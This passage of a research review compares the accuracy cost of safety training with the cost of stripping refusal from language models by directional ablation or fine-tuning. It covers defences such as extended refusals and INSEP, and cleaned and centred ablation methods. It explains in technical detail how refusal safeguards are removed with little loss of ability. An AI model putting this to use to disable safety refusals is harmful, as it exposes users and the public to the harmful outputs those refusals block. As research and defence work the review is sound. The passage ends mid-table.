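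Neither has to hold. Accuracy could stay at 60%, for example. Most studies can't distinguish these outcomes because they measure only two of the three accuracies. Studies of safety training measure A and B. Studies of ablation start from a chat model that already refuses, so they measure B and C. They usually can't measure A because developers seldom publish the version from before safety training.

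### Teaching a model to refuse mathematics, then to answer it again

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, came closest to measuring all three. It is hard to grade the answer to a harmful request, so they made harmless subjects forbidden instead. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to refuse either school mathematics (GSM8K) or biology (WMDP). Both sizes then refused about 95% of the mathematics questions. Next, the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions and answers in the forbidden subject, and calculated the share of the original accuracy that was missing:

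(A − C)/A

The 70-billion-parameter model originally scored 93.9% on mathematics and 79.2% on biology. After the second round of training, it answered again, with accuracy close to the original scores.

The cost of adding refusal is harder to measure, because refusals count as wrong answers. The researchers therefore tested the refusing 8-billion-parameter models on subjects unrelated to the ones they refused. The model that refused mathematics went from 83.6% to 84.6% on 1,425 MMLU questions in the social sciences and humanities. The model that refused biology went from 88.5% to 87.0% on the easiest problems in MATH, the collection that MATH-500 comes from. Both changes could be due to chance. Two separate runs on the MMLU questions would have to differ by 2.7 points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. Detecting a 1.5-point fall on MATH would take about 3,700 problems,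 far more than it has at its easiest level.

So these models could learn to refuse and then unlearn it without lasting damage. But because A, B and C were all about equal, we can't tell whether removing refusal undoes the damage from adding it or does equal damage itself. The second round of training also used answers in the forbidden subject, so it could have repaired damage that another way of removing refusal would have left in place. Neither subject required the long chains of thought where safety training has done the most harm.

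### Does ablation ever restore lost reasoning?

If safety training had weakened chat models and ablation reversed the damage, scores should tend to rise after ablation, but most scores fell in Arditi and colleagues' 13 models. The largest GSM8K gain in Richard Young's 2025 study, 1.5 points, could be due to chance. Across the 42 edited models in the main part of Young's 2026 study, the average change over five tests ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points, and the best of 42 noisy results will usually look like a gain even if the edits do nothing. There is therefore no good evidence that ablation has restored reasoning in any of these models.

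That is weak evidence against reversal, because these chat models may have had little reasoning ability to regain. A fair test needs a model known to have lost some, such as s1.1-32B after training on DirectRefusal's short refusals.

There is a reason to expect ablation to restore only part of such a loss. Suppose safety training changes a weight matrix from W to W + D. Ablating the refusal direction r then gives

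W + D − r(rᵀD) − r(rᵀW)

The term r(rᵀD) is the part of the safety training that ablation undoes. Its squared size is at most the squared size of D divided by D's stable rank. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found stable ranks of about 40 to 100 in most layers after full fine-tuning, so ablation would undo at most 2.5% of the squared size of a typical change. The last term, r(rᵀW), is the part ablation removes from what the model already had before safety training.

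Small changes to the weights can still have large effects. For example, a model trained on short refusals might cut its reasoning short on mathematics problems because those problems now slightly activate the refusal direction. Deleting the direction could then restore much of the lost accuracy.

### Accuracy lost per point of harmful score

A common scale would help to compare the two costs. One candidate is the number of accuracy points a model loses for each point by which its harmful score changes. These are the results for Huang and colleagues' safety training:

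| Model and test | Training data | Accuracy lost (points) | Harmful score removed (points) | Loss per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B, average of three tests | DirectRefusal | 30.9 | 59.6 | 0.52 |
| s1.1-32B, average of three tests | SafeChain | 7.1 | 29.6 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 32B, GPQA | DirectRefusal | 15.2 | 44.4 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 32B, GPQA | SafeChain | 1.0 | 8.6 | 0.12 |
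| LIMO 32B, GPQA | DirectRefusal | 14.6 | 28.3 | 0.52 |
| LIMO 32B, GPQA | SafeChain | 8.1 | −1.0 | undefined |

For s1.1-32B, short refusals reduce reasoning accuracy about twice as much per point of safety gained as SafeChain's long chains of thought. The SafeChain figure is very uncertain, though, because sampling error on the reasoning tests means it could be anywhere from about zero to 0.53. The figure for short refusals could be between 0.38 and 0.65. This measure can't be applied to LIMO, which lost accuracy without becoming any safer.

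The loss from the same kind of training data can also vary. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that the same two kinds of data lowered the average reasoning accuracy of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by only 4.3 points (DirectRefusal) and 5.1 points (SafeChain), reversing which one causes the larger loss.

We can put ablation on a similar scale. Richard Young's stronger edit of Gemma 4 31B lowered refusal by 68.8 points and average ability by 21.4 points, or 0.31 points of ability per point of refusal. His standard edit of Mistral Small 3.2 lowered refusal by 69.6 points with no measurable loss on GSM8K, so its ratio is about zero. Most ablations of chat models are near the low end of this range, so removing refusal appears to reduce ability much less than adding it does.

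But the comparison isn't fair yet, because Huang and colleagues trained reasoning models and tested them on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, whereas most ablation studies used chat models and easier tests, which are less sensitive to small errors. The edits also differ in size and in how many directions they change.

The denominators also differ, because a reply that isn't a refusal isn't necessarily harmful. In Young's main comparison, a second classifier judged 75.1% of the edited models' non-refusals to be harmful. If that share also applied to the stronger edit of Gemma 4 31B, its ratio would rise from 0.31 to about 0.41.

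### Training that makes removal costly

Developers can also change the balance between the two costs on purpose. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that refusal is easy to delete because most refusals are short and formulaic. They fine-tuned three chat models on longer ones, which begin with a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse, then explain the ethical reasons. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the models' usefulness. Then they ablated both the original models and the retrained ones, with these results on MMLU:

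| Model | Points lost by adding extended refusals | Points then lost by ablation | Harmful requests still refused | Points lost by ablating the original model | Harmful requests still refused by the ablated original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.1 | 4.6 | 92.7% | 0.7 | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 90.9% | 1.6 | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.3 | 5.2 | 96.7% | 1.3 | 13.6% |

In Llama 2 7B and the smallest Qwen model, trying to remove refusal lowered MMLU about four times as much as adding the extended refusals had, and it removed very little refusal. Neither form of symmetry holds in these two models. Per point of refusal removed, ablation lowered MMLU by 0.63 points in the retrained Llama model, compared with 0.01 in the original. Qwen2.5 3B kept both its refusal and its MMLU score, so a model can resist ablation without losing accuracy.

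Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that extended refusals spread refusal over more of the model and tie it more closely to general ability. But their procedure may explain some of the extra loss. They picked the direction that removed the most refusal while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent, which allows a fair amount of damage, and they didn't compare it with a random direction. The refusal rates may also be too high, because the judge labelled replies as safe or unsafe, so a model that gave only the neutral overview could count as having refused.

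*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) offers some support for the idea that repetitive wording makes refusal easier to remove. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, refusals that all start the same way concentrated the effect of training in a few directions. Fine-tuning on refusals with more varied openings could spread that effect over more directions and make ablation less effective.

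Another kind of defence makes ablation fail without making it costly. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, train a model so that harmful and harmless requests look alike along the direction that ablation would delete. They measure how far each request's activation extends along that direction and reduce the quantity

separability = (difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances)

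If the averages are 4 apart and each variance is 1, separability is 16/2 = 8. Moving the averages to 1 apart lowers it to 0.5. Other terms in the training loss preserve the model's original refusals and its answers to harmless requests, so the model has to base its refusals on something other than the distance between the averages.

On Qwen2.5 7B, the most effective of five attacks produced an average harm score of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.85 without the defence. The defended model scored 78.3% on MMLU and the original 78.2%, so adding the defence did not measurably reduce knowledge, but MMLU doesn't measure effects on long reasoning. Brugere and colleagues also did not test harmful fine-tuning, which might remove refusal in a different way.

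Some of the rival defences that Brugere and colleagues tested seemed to work because they had damaged the model. One made a small Llama model refuse 86% of harmless requests. Another came from *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026), which reports a loss of less than half a point on MMLU for Llama 3 8B but a greater loss of usefulness for Gemma 2 9B. When Brugere and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5 7B, the MMLU score fell by 12 points and only about half of the replies were coherent.

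### What theory predicts

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Robin Young, 2026; not the author of the ablation studies) gives a simple geometric account. Let v be the direction that represents safety and c the direction in which an ability improves fastest, both of length one. If training shifts the activations by δ, safety changes by v·δ and the ability by c·δ. Suppose v·c = −0.2. A shift of length 10 along v then lowers the ability by 2, and the opposite shift raises it by 2. In this approximation, exactly undoing the shift restores the ability, so C = A.

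The paper defines the tax rate for one ability as (v·c)², here 0.04. Training that avoids the ability's direction can still achieve √(1 − 0.04) = 98% of the safety gain, so avoiding a small overlap should sacrifice little safety. Squaring discards the sign, so whether a step towards safety lowers or raises the ability can't be determined from the rate alone. Robin Young doesn't offer the existing studies as evidence for the theory, since any model with an adjustable overlap would fit them too.

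Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, predict that steering in either direction reduces ability. They assume that adding a vector to a model's activations disturbs unrelated answers at random. Under this assumption, behaviour changes roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering, while the loss of ability grows with the square of that strength. They steered a pretrained Llama 2 model towards harmless behaviour and its chat version towards harmful behaviour. On both MMLU and programming problems, ability peaked near zero steering and fell roughly as a parabola.

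Adding refusal and removing it reduce reasoning ability by close to equal amounts, but both edits start from models that training has already settled. An edit that exactly reversed an earlier one would instead recover the lost ability. Suppose that the loss in ability equals the squared distance from the point where ability peaks, and that safety training moves a model from a peak at (0, 0) to (3, 4), where the first number measures refusal. The loss is then 3² + 4² = 25. Deleting refusal moves the model to (0, 4), where the loss is 16, so the model regains 9 of the 25. If further training has meanwhile moved the peak to (3, 4), the same deletion causes a loss of 9 instead. Whether removal helps or hurts could therefore depend on how much ordinary training followed the safety training.

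If the loss in reasoning ability grows with the square of the change to the model, larger changes would also lose more reasoning ability per point of harmful score removed. Training on short refusals lowered s1.1-32B's harmful score twice as much as training on SafeChain did. If harmful score falls in proportion to the change, SafeChain's 7.1-point reasoning loss implies a loss of 28.7 points for short refusals, close to the 30.9 that Huang and colleagues measured. But the same calculation predicts a loss of 27 points for the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, which lost only 15. Wolf and colleagues also caution that fine-tuning, unlike steering, may not disturb other abilities at random.

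Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, study a different situation, in which someone trains an aligned model on a new task while trying to keep it safe. If the training includes safety examples with weight λ, they prove that the shortfall on the new task is at most

λ × (sum over shared requests of how often the request occurs in the safety data × the KL divergence between the two sets of desired answers)

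When the safety examples and the task have no requests in common, this limit is zero. Mathematics problems rarely resemble harmful requests, so the theorem gives no reason to expect safety training to reduce mathematical ability much, provided that the training covers both. Huang and colleagues trained on short refusals without any mathematics, so the large loss they found doesn't contradict the theorem.

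The proof assumes the model can learn all the desired answers, which rules out a conflict caused by limited capacity. It also doesn't cover removing refusal. Chen and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 7B, using general instruction data as a substitute for safety data. As predicted, the shortfall was smallest for a programming task, which had little in common with that data.

### An experiment that would decide it

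The best starting point is a reasoning model with weak refusal and a large known safety tax. s1.1-32B qualifies, with an average accuracy of 63.4% before training on short refusals and 32.5% after it. Researchers would then remove refusal until the harmful score returned to its original 60.4%, and run the same reasoning tests again. The possible outcomes are far apart:

| Outcome | Accuracy after removal |
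|---|---|
| Reversal | 63.4% |
| No further change | 32.5% |
| Equal cost | 1.6% |

Researchers should do this separately with directional ablation and with harmful fine-tuning, since the two may give different results. The fine-tuning examples should contain no mathematics or science, so that they don't restore any ability that safety training damaged. Applying the same edits to the original s1.1-32B would show how much harm they do when there is little refusal to remove, and random edits of matched size would be a second control. Researchers should also count refusals and unfinished answers separately.

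The experiment also needs a version of the model that became safe without losing accuracy, such as one trained with rewritten examples and low-rank updates. Because that version has no earlier loss to reverse, any fall in its accuracy would come from the removal alone. Detecting a small fall takes more questions. With 2,000 problems and about 10% of the answers changing, a paired comparison has a standard error of √200/2,000, or 0.7 points, and would detect a 2-point loss about four times out of five. Researchers should also repeat the safety training and the removal with several random seeds.

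## When removing refusal hurts reasoning, is the edit imprecise or the machinery shared?

Imprecise edits probably cause most of the damage in ordinary chat models, since researchers have several times reduced side effects by changing what they delete, while removing at least as much refusal. The larger losses in reasoning models may have a different cause, but nobody has yet run the comparison needed to find out.

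A measured refusal direction can include any topic, style or reasoning content that differs between the refused and answered requests. Under the imprecision hypothesis, reasoning suffers only because the edit removes this extra content along with refusal. Under the shared-machinery hypothesis, the model uses some of the same components to refuse and to reason, so removing even a perfectly measured direction would harm reasoning.

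Better edits will eliminate the reasoning losses if imprecision causes them, but no edit can remove them entirely if refusal and reasoning share machinery.

### How much a small overlap deletes

In Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that takes images as well as text, Cristofano (2026), in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, measured a cosine similarity of about −0.22 between the refusal direction and a direction for logic, and about 0.18 with one for coding. Let c be the logic direction, with length one. Deleting the refusal direction r from it leaves

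c′ = c − r(r·c), with squared length 1 − (r·c)² = 1 − 0.22² = 0.952

The edit therefore removes 4.8% of the logic direction's squared length, which shortens the direction by 2.45%. The cosine's minus sign doesn't matter because the cosine is squared. The edit shortens the coding direction by 1.6%.

These overlaps are small but far larger than random directions would produce. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√4,096, or 0.016. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports cosines of about 0 ± 0.02 between random directions and a measured one in Qwen3-4B. This matches the formula, which gives 1/√2,560, or 0.020, for that model's 2,560-dimensional activations.

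Random directions are a weak baseline, though, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and the difference between any two groups of prompts will tend to lie along those directions. If nearly all the variation lay in about 20 directions, two unrelated differences would typically have a cosine of about 0.22 (1/√20). A better baseline would be the cosine between the refusal direction and the difference between two arbitrary groups of harmless prompts. Without that baseline, a cosine of 0.22 doesn't show that refusal has any special connection with logic.

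The 2.45% describes the logic direction on its own. In a real activation, the error in a reading along c also depends on how much of r the activation contains. In the forced-letter study, the refusal direction made up about 3% of the activation's length on harmless prompts. With a cosine of 0.22, the error would be 0.22 × 3%, or 0.7% of the activation's length. But in one Gemma model, the share on harmless prompts is 44%, so the same cosine would give an error of 9.7%.

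Later layers are nonlinear, so they may remove an error of this size or amplify it. Suppose a later layer carries a digit in a sum only when its reading exceeds 1, and the edit lowers every reading by 4.8%. A reading of 1.20 falls to 1.14, so the layer still carries the digit, but a reading of 1.03 falls to 0.98, and the layer fails to carry it.

Real models show something like this. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that small changes to an activation barely affect the output within certain regions, while activations from different regions lead to different predictions. The boundaries between regions get sharper as models grow and train for longer. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that models are more sensitive along some directions than others. That study measures a disturbance by how many degrees it rotates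 the activation. Deleting a component that makes up 3% of the activation's length rotates it by 1.7 degrees, and deleting one that makes up 44% rotates it by 26 degrees.

A small overlap could do large damage, especially over a long solution where small errors compound, but we can't tell from the cosine alone whether it does.

### Cleaning the direction

Cristofano's answer is to clean the direction before deleting it. The idea is to choose some abilities and features of style worth protecting, estimate how much of the raw direction they account for, and take that part out. If the imprecision hypothesis is right, the cleaned direction should still remove refusal but do less damage. He compared the two on five models:

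| Model | Harmful requests refused: unedited | Raw direction | Cleaned direction | KL divergence: raw | KL divergence: cleaned | Change in perplexity: raw | Change in perplexity: cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 83.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.622 | 0.018 | +1.57 | +0.03 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 84.0% | 0% | 0% | 2.088 | 0.044 | +0.43 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.8% | 42% | 2% | 1.337 | 0.016 | +0.66 | +0.00 |
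| Ministral 3B | 95.5% | 0% | 2% | 0.097 | 0.018 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| Ministral 14B | 91.9% | 12% | 0% | 0.723 | 0.026 | +1.00 | +0.04 |

On Qwen3-VL-4B, the raw and cleaned directions both removed all refusals, but the raw direction caused 47 times as much divergence. In two other models, the cleaned direction removed more refusals and changed the model less. This is the strongest evidence for imprecision, because if these models had needed the protected content to refuse, excluding it from the edit should have left more refusals in place.

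Cristofano concludes that the loss of ability after ablation may be an artefact of imprecise edits rather than an inherent trade-off. His measurements aren't enough to support this, because he never tested whether the models could solve problems. He argues that accuracy is too blunt to reveal early damage, so he measured how well each model predicted the text of mathematics and programming examples. Perplexity on GSM8K rose by at most 0.04 after the cleaned edit and fell in three of the five models. But in this test the model always sees the correct earlier steps, so a mistake can't carry forward and ruin the answer. He also gives these figures only for the unedited models and the cleaned edit, so there is no evidence that the raw edit hurt mathematics in these models or that cleaning repaired the damage.

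The general measures of damage are also inconsistent with each other. Qwen3-VL-4B had by far the highest divergence, yet its perplexity on ordinary text rose by only 7%, compared with 22% in Qwen3-VL-2B. The divergence covers only one token, and Young found single-token divergence to be a poor guide to lost ability.

Cristofano's raw edits were also unusually damaging. Four of the five had a divergence above 0.6, whereas Young's edits of Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3.8-27B removed most refusals while staying under 0.1. In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, Petrov (2026) eliminated a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model's refusals of ten test requests at a divergence of about 0.005, using a direction that still contained much topic content. A contaminated direction can evidently be almost harmless, and a cleaning method looks better when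 the raw edit is a bad one. Cristofano also adjusted the strength of the cleaned edit and applied it in several passes, so the raw and cleaned edits may have differed in more than their direction.

Finally, he chose the protected concepts by hand, and he accepts that the list may miss other abilities. In the one model for which he gives a figure, these concepts accounted for only about 3.5% of the variation in the raw direction. That is hard to reconcile with the cosine of −0.22 in the same model, which implies that logic alone should account for 4.8%, unless the two figures come from different layers or the fitting method lowered the estimate. It is also unclear why such a small correction should matter. Removing 3.5% of the squared length leaves a direction whose cosine with the original is √0.965, or 0.98, so the two edits delete almost the same thing, yet one changes the model's predictions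 far more.

### Deleting the average along with the signal

The edit may be imprecise because the raw refusal direction overlaps with the model's average activation. Activations for all kinds of prompts cluster around a shared average that can be far from zero. Suppose harmless prompts average 5 units along the refusal direction and harmful prompts average 8. Only 3 units separate them, but ablation sets the component to zero, which removes an average of 8 units from the harmful prompts and 5 from the harmless ones. The model then has to continue from activations unlike any it normally produces.

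This harm could occur without any overlap between refusal and a particular ability. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes between pushing activations outside their usual range and altering other features that share the edit's direction.

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, worked out what the average does when someone deletes the refusal direction after a model's last layer. At that point the model has only to convert the activation into a score for each possible next token, which makes the effect exact. Apart from a rescaling that leaves the ranking of tokens alone, the edit changes each score by

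−√d × cos(x, r) × (a fixed amount for that token)

where d is the number of entries in the activation x. The cosine determines how strongly the edit acts. In Gemma 2 9B it averaged 0.68 on harmful prompts and 0.44 on harmless ones, so the edit acted about two-thirds as strongly on requests that had nothing to do with refusal. In Qwen2.5 7B, the averages were 0.53 and −0.02, which is close to what a precise edit should look like.

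Their correction, centred ablation, removes the direction's overlap with the average and then deletes what remains of the direction. In Gemma 2 9B, half of the replies to harmful requests collapsed into repetition after the usual edit, compared with 1% after the centred edit. Both edits produced the same share of fluent harmful answers (14%), so the centred edit didn't do less damage by removing less refusal.

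Dang and Ngo also counted how many answers to 100 ordinary requests changed substantially after each edit. The overlap column gives the size of the cosine between the usual refusal direction and the average harmless activation:

| Model | Overlap with the average | Answers rewritten: usual edit | Answers rewritten: centred edit | MMLU: unedited | MMLU: usual edit | MMLU: centred edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
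| Gemma 2 9B | 0.47 | 73% | 33% | 69.8 | 69.4 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.44 | 44% | 26% | 56.5 | 55.8 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 46% | 34% | 64.0 | 64.0 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.32 | 88% | 71% | 56.4 | 57.1 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.13 | 68% | 63% | 61.1 | 60.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.04 | 35% | 34% | 71.5 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.03 | 30% | 30% | 67.9 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.02 | 59% | 60% | 43.5 | 42.8 | 43.0 |

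Centring helped most where the overlap was largest and made little difference where it was small, as the explanation predicts. The explanation is clearly incomplete, since the centred edit still rewrote 71% of one model's answers. However, a judge model usually rated the new answers about as good as the old ones.

MMLU scores moved by at most 0.7 points, even in the model that rewrote 88% of its answers, because the researchers scored only which of four letters the model chose. GSM8K is a more useful check because the models wrote out their solutions. Gemma 2 9B solved 83 of 100 problems after editing, compared with 84 before, although the usual edit had ruined half of its replies to harmful requests. A sample of 100 could easily miss a loss of several points. So far, the average activation has been proven to cause broken text and rewritten answers, but not lost reasoning.

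The study couldn't have settled that anyway. An edit after the last layer can change which word the model picks, and a bad choice can cause errors in later steps. But the edit can't disrupt the calculation inside the layers, because that calculation has already finished. Most of the edits that reduced reasoning ability also acted on earlier layers, where the exact formula doesn't apply, and Dang and Ngo make no claim about those edits.

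Their result suggests another possible explanation for Cristofano's. Two directions with a cosine of 0.98 can still differ by up to 0.19 in their overlap with the average activation. If the style features he protected resembled the average, cleaning would have removed some of that overlap, and the improvement would have little to do with protecting logic or code. Measuring the overlap before and after cleaning would be a quick check.

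### Evidence for shared machinery

The most direct evidence comes from *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers looked for safety-critical neurons (individual values computed inside the model's layers) by comparing harmful requests with reworded versions that made the model more certain to refuse. They then set the neurons most associated with refusal to zero. Harmful answers became more common, as expected, and accuracy in mathematics fell by 18.2%. Setting the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero lowered accuracy by 7.3%.

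Shared machinery would produce this gap, but the control matches only the number of neurons, not the size of the change. Yan and colleagues picked the neurons whose activity rose most when the model refused, and those are probably more active than average. Switching off a more active neuron disturbs the model more, regardless of what the neuron does.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a part of the weights that serves safety alone. They identified the strongest directions in which safety or alignment training had changed five Llama and Qwen models, fine-tuned the models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples, and removed the part of the new training that lay along those directions. Compared with removing random directions, this reduced GSM8K accuracy faster and harmfulness at about the same rate. They found no safety-only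 directions in the activations either.

That is good evidence that safety training and mathematics training use the same sensitive parts of a model. It is weaker evidence about deleting refusal, because Ponkshe and colleagues removed part of what a model had just learned and left its existing abilities alone. Alignment training also teaches much more than refusal, so its strongest directions may mostly concern following instructions.

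*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) points out that a model has to understand a request before it can recognise it as harmful, so refusal must depend on general abilities. This is surely true, but those abilities don't depend on refusal in turn. Similarly, you can remove a smoke alarm without cutting the house's power. The shared-machinery hypothesis holds only if reasoning depends on something that the edit deletes.

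For ordinary chat models, the results of the better edits are evidence against shared machinery. Young's edit of Mistral Small 3.2 removed most refusals and left reasoning intact on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, and one such edit is enough to show that removing refusal doesn't have to hurt reasoning. Yi-1.5-9B's large drop on GSM8K also looks more like the result of a bad edit, since two other edits left its score intact, though they may have removed less refusal. In reasoning models, no edit has yet been shown to remove most refusals while preserving performance on problems as hard as AIME. Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect that refusal and reasoning are partly entangled in these models, but they didn't try a cleaned direction.

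### A test between the two

The test is to give one reasoning model several edits and run the same hard problems after each. Damage that survives cleaning and exceeds the damage from unrelated edits of equal size would favour shared machinery:

| Edit | Imprecision predicts | Shared machinery predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Raw refusal direction | A loss | A loss |
| Cleaned and centred direction, removing as much refusal | Little loss, about the same as from an unrelated edit | Most of the loss remains |
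| Unrelated direction, edit of equal size | Little loss | Clearly less loss than from the cleaned direction |

Suppose accuracy is 60% before any edit, 50% after the raw edit, 57% after the cleaned edit and 59% after an unrelated edit. Imprecision would then account for 7 of the 10 lost points and general disturbance for 1. Shared machinery could explain at most the remaining 2, because the cleaning may have missed some of the imprecision. If those 2 points were still lost as researchers protected more abilities, shared machinery would become a more likely explanation.

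The choice of unrelated direction could determine the result. Nguyen and colleagues found that deleting random directions barely changed chat models' MMLU scores, but random directions may be too easy a comparison. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes an experiment by Gurnee in which replacing an activation with an imperfect reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than a random error of the same size did. Deleting the refusal direction might therefore do more damage than deleting a random one simply because the refusal direction represents something meaningful. A direction separating two harmless topics, such as cooking and travel, would be a harder and fairer comparison.

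Researchers also have to compare edits that remove the same amount of refusal, and they should count only fluent replies when measuring it, because judges can disagree widely about collapsed text. When Dang and Ngo gave two standard judges 120 collapsed replies from Gemma 2 9B, one classified 1.7% as harmful and the other 98.3%.

Cleaning could also spare reasoning but bring the refusals back. This would be evidence for shared machinery, even if it looked like a failed edit, because it would mean the model had been using the protected content to refuse.

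## What do the side effects reveal about how refusal is represented?

Combined with other evidence, side effects narrow the possibilities for how a model represents refusal, but they can't establish it alone. In ordinary chat models, refusal seems to depend on several signals that reasoning mostly doesn't need, and recognising harm seems to be partly separate from refusing. Reasoning models lose more reasoning ability when edited, possibly because refusal and reasoning share more signals in them, but there are other possible explanations.

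### One direction

The simplest possibility is that one direction represents only refusal, in which case an accurate edit should remove nearly all refusals without affecting reasoning. The chat models that Arditi and colleagues edited came close to this, losing less than a point on average, and their online post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* calls the direction a "feature" of the model. Young's edit of Mistral Small 3.2 also fits, since it removed most refusals with no measurable loss of reasoning.

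A direction can control refusal without being the only thing that represents it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) adds that an edit that changes refusal on the tested prompts may not have the same effect on new kinds of prompts.

### A cone of directions

Wollschläger and colleagues found that many directions control refusal in the same model. They searched for sets of directions b₁, b₂, …, b_N, all at right angles to one another, such that every combination

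r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

also controls refusal. Adding r should make the model refuse more, and deleting it should make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. Two such directions and all their combinations fill a quarter of a plane. Three or more fill a region that widens out from a point, which the researchers call a cone.

They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. However, the five dimensions are not five separate mechanisms. As they added dimensions, more of the directions inside the cone worked poorly, and this began at fewer dimensions in smaller Qwen models. In the smallest Gemma model, performance dropped sharply beyond four dimensions.

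If refusal is represented by a cone of directions, we may learn little about refusal itself from the side effects of deleting one of them. Suppose that b₁ is at right angles to a direction the model uses for reasoning, and that b₂ has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with it. Deleting b₁ removes none of the reasoning direction. Deleting b₂ removes 0.3² = 9% of its squared length, and deleting the direction halfway between b₁ and b₂ removes 4.5%. All three edits remove refusal, so the damage to reasoning depends on which direction the researchers chose. The TruthfulQA results are consistent with this, because deleting the optimised direction removed about as much refusal as deleting the usual one but lowered scores by 40% less.

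### Right angles and independence

Two orthogonal directions, r and v, might still be parts of one mechanism. Deleting v leaves the amount of r unchanged at the point of the edit, but later layers compute new values from the edited activation, and those values can contain more or less of r than they would have without the edit. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the usual one, and deleting either direction weakened the other in later layers.

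They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if deleting either one leaves the cosine similarity between the other and the activations unchanged in every layer. The researchers found several such refusal directions. Deleting each new one removed less refusal than deleting the last, but more than deleting random directions. In the smallest Gemma model, deleting several together removed more refusal than deleting one, and deleting four or more removed more than deleting the usual single direction. Deleting several ordinary refusal directions from different layers did not produce this improvement.

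That is good evidence for more than one refusal mechanism. However, the researchers enforced independence only on harmful requests and at one token position, and they optimised every direction towards the same target replies. They also compared refusal directions only with each other. Applying the same test to a refusal direction and an arithmetic direction would be more informative than measuring the cosine between them, because the test would account for the effects of later layers.

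### Different kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 categories of refusal in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some categories cover harmful requests, such as those for hate speech or help with crimes, and others cover requests that are too incomplete to answer or that ask for something the model can't do. Each category had its own direction, and in Gemma 2 9B the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6.

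Yet adding any of the directions had much the same effect. Strong steering along any one of them made Gemma 2 refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in wording. For example, the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the hate speech direction produced moral judgements. Differences in refusal rate between directions would be hard to see when all the rates are near 100%, but the researchers report a similar pattern with weaker steering.

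Deleting the directions gave a different result. On a pooled set of harmful prompts that the models had refused, deleting one category's direction reversed at most 14% of Gemma 2's refusals and 39% of Llama 3's. Deleting a direction computed from a mixture of all the categories reversed 81% of Gemma 2's refusals and 70% of Llama 3's. The gap was smaller in Qwen, where deleting one category's direction reversed 74% of refusals and deleting the mixed direction reversed 87%.

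A shared core could explain both results. Suppose each category's direction is c + t, where c is common to all categories, t is specific to one, and all these parts have length one and are at right angles. Two category directions then have a cosine of 0.5, in the middle of the observed range. Adding either one adds c, so both cause refusal. But deleting c + t₁ from an activation c + t₂ leaves

c + t₂ − ½(c + t₁) = ½c − ½t₁ + t₂

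so half the core survives. In the average of all 11 directions, the specific parts mostly cancel out, and deleting that average removes the core completely.

### Sparse autoencoder features

The researchers looked for such a core with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's fixed direction, and each z is how active that feature is. Training pushes almost all the z values to zero for any one input, so a feature tends to be active for a narrow range of inputs that people can try to describe. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports a small set of features active across many kinds of refusal and many others active in only one or a few, such as features for legal disclaimers.

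This matches the picture of a core with specific parts, but the features may not be the units the model uses. Joshi and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder finds one sparse description of the activations, and that others may fit equally well. Automatically generated explanations of features can also score highly when the underlying structure is random.

Disabling features and observing the effect is stronger evidence. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, did this in Gemma 2 9B with two kinds of refusal, one for harmful requests and one for questions about the model itself, such as what its hidden instructions are:

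| Features disabled | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
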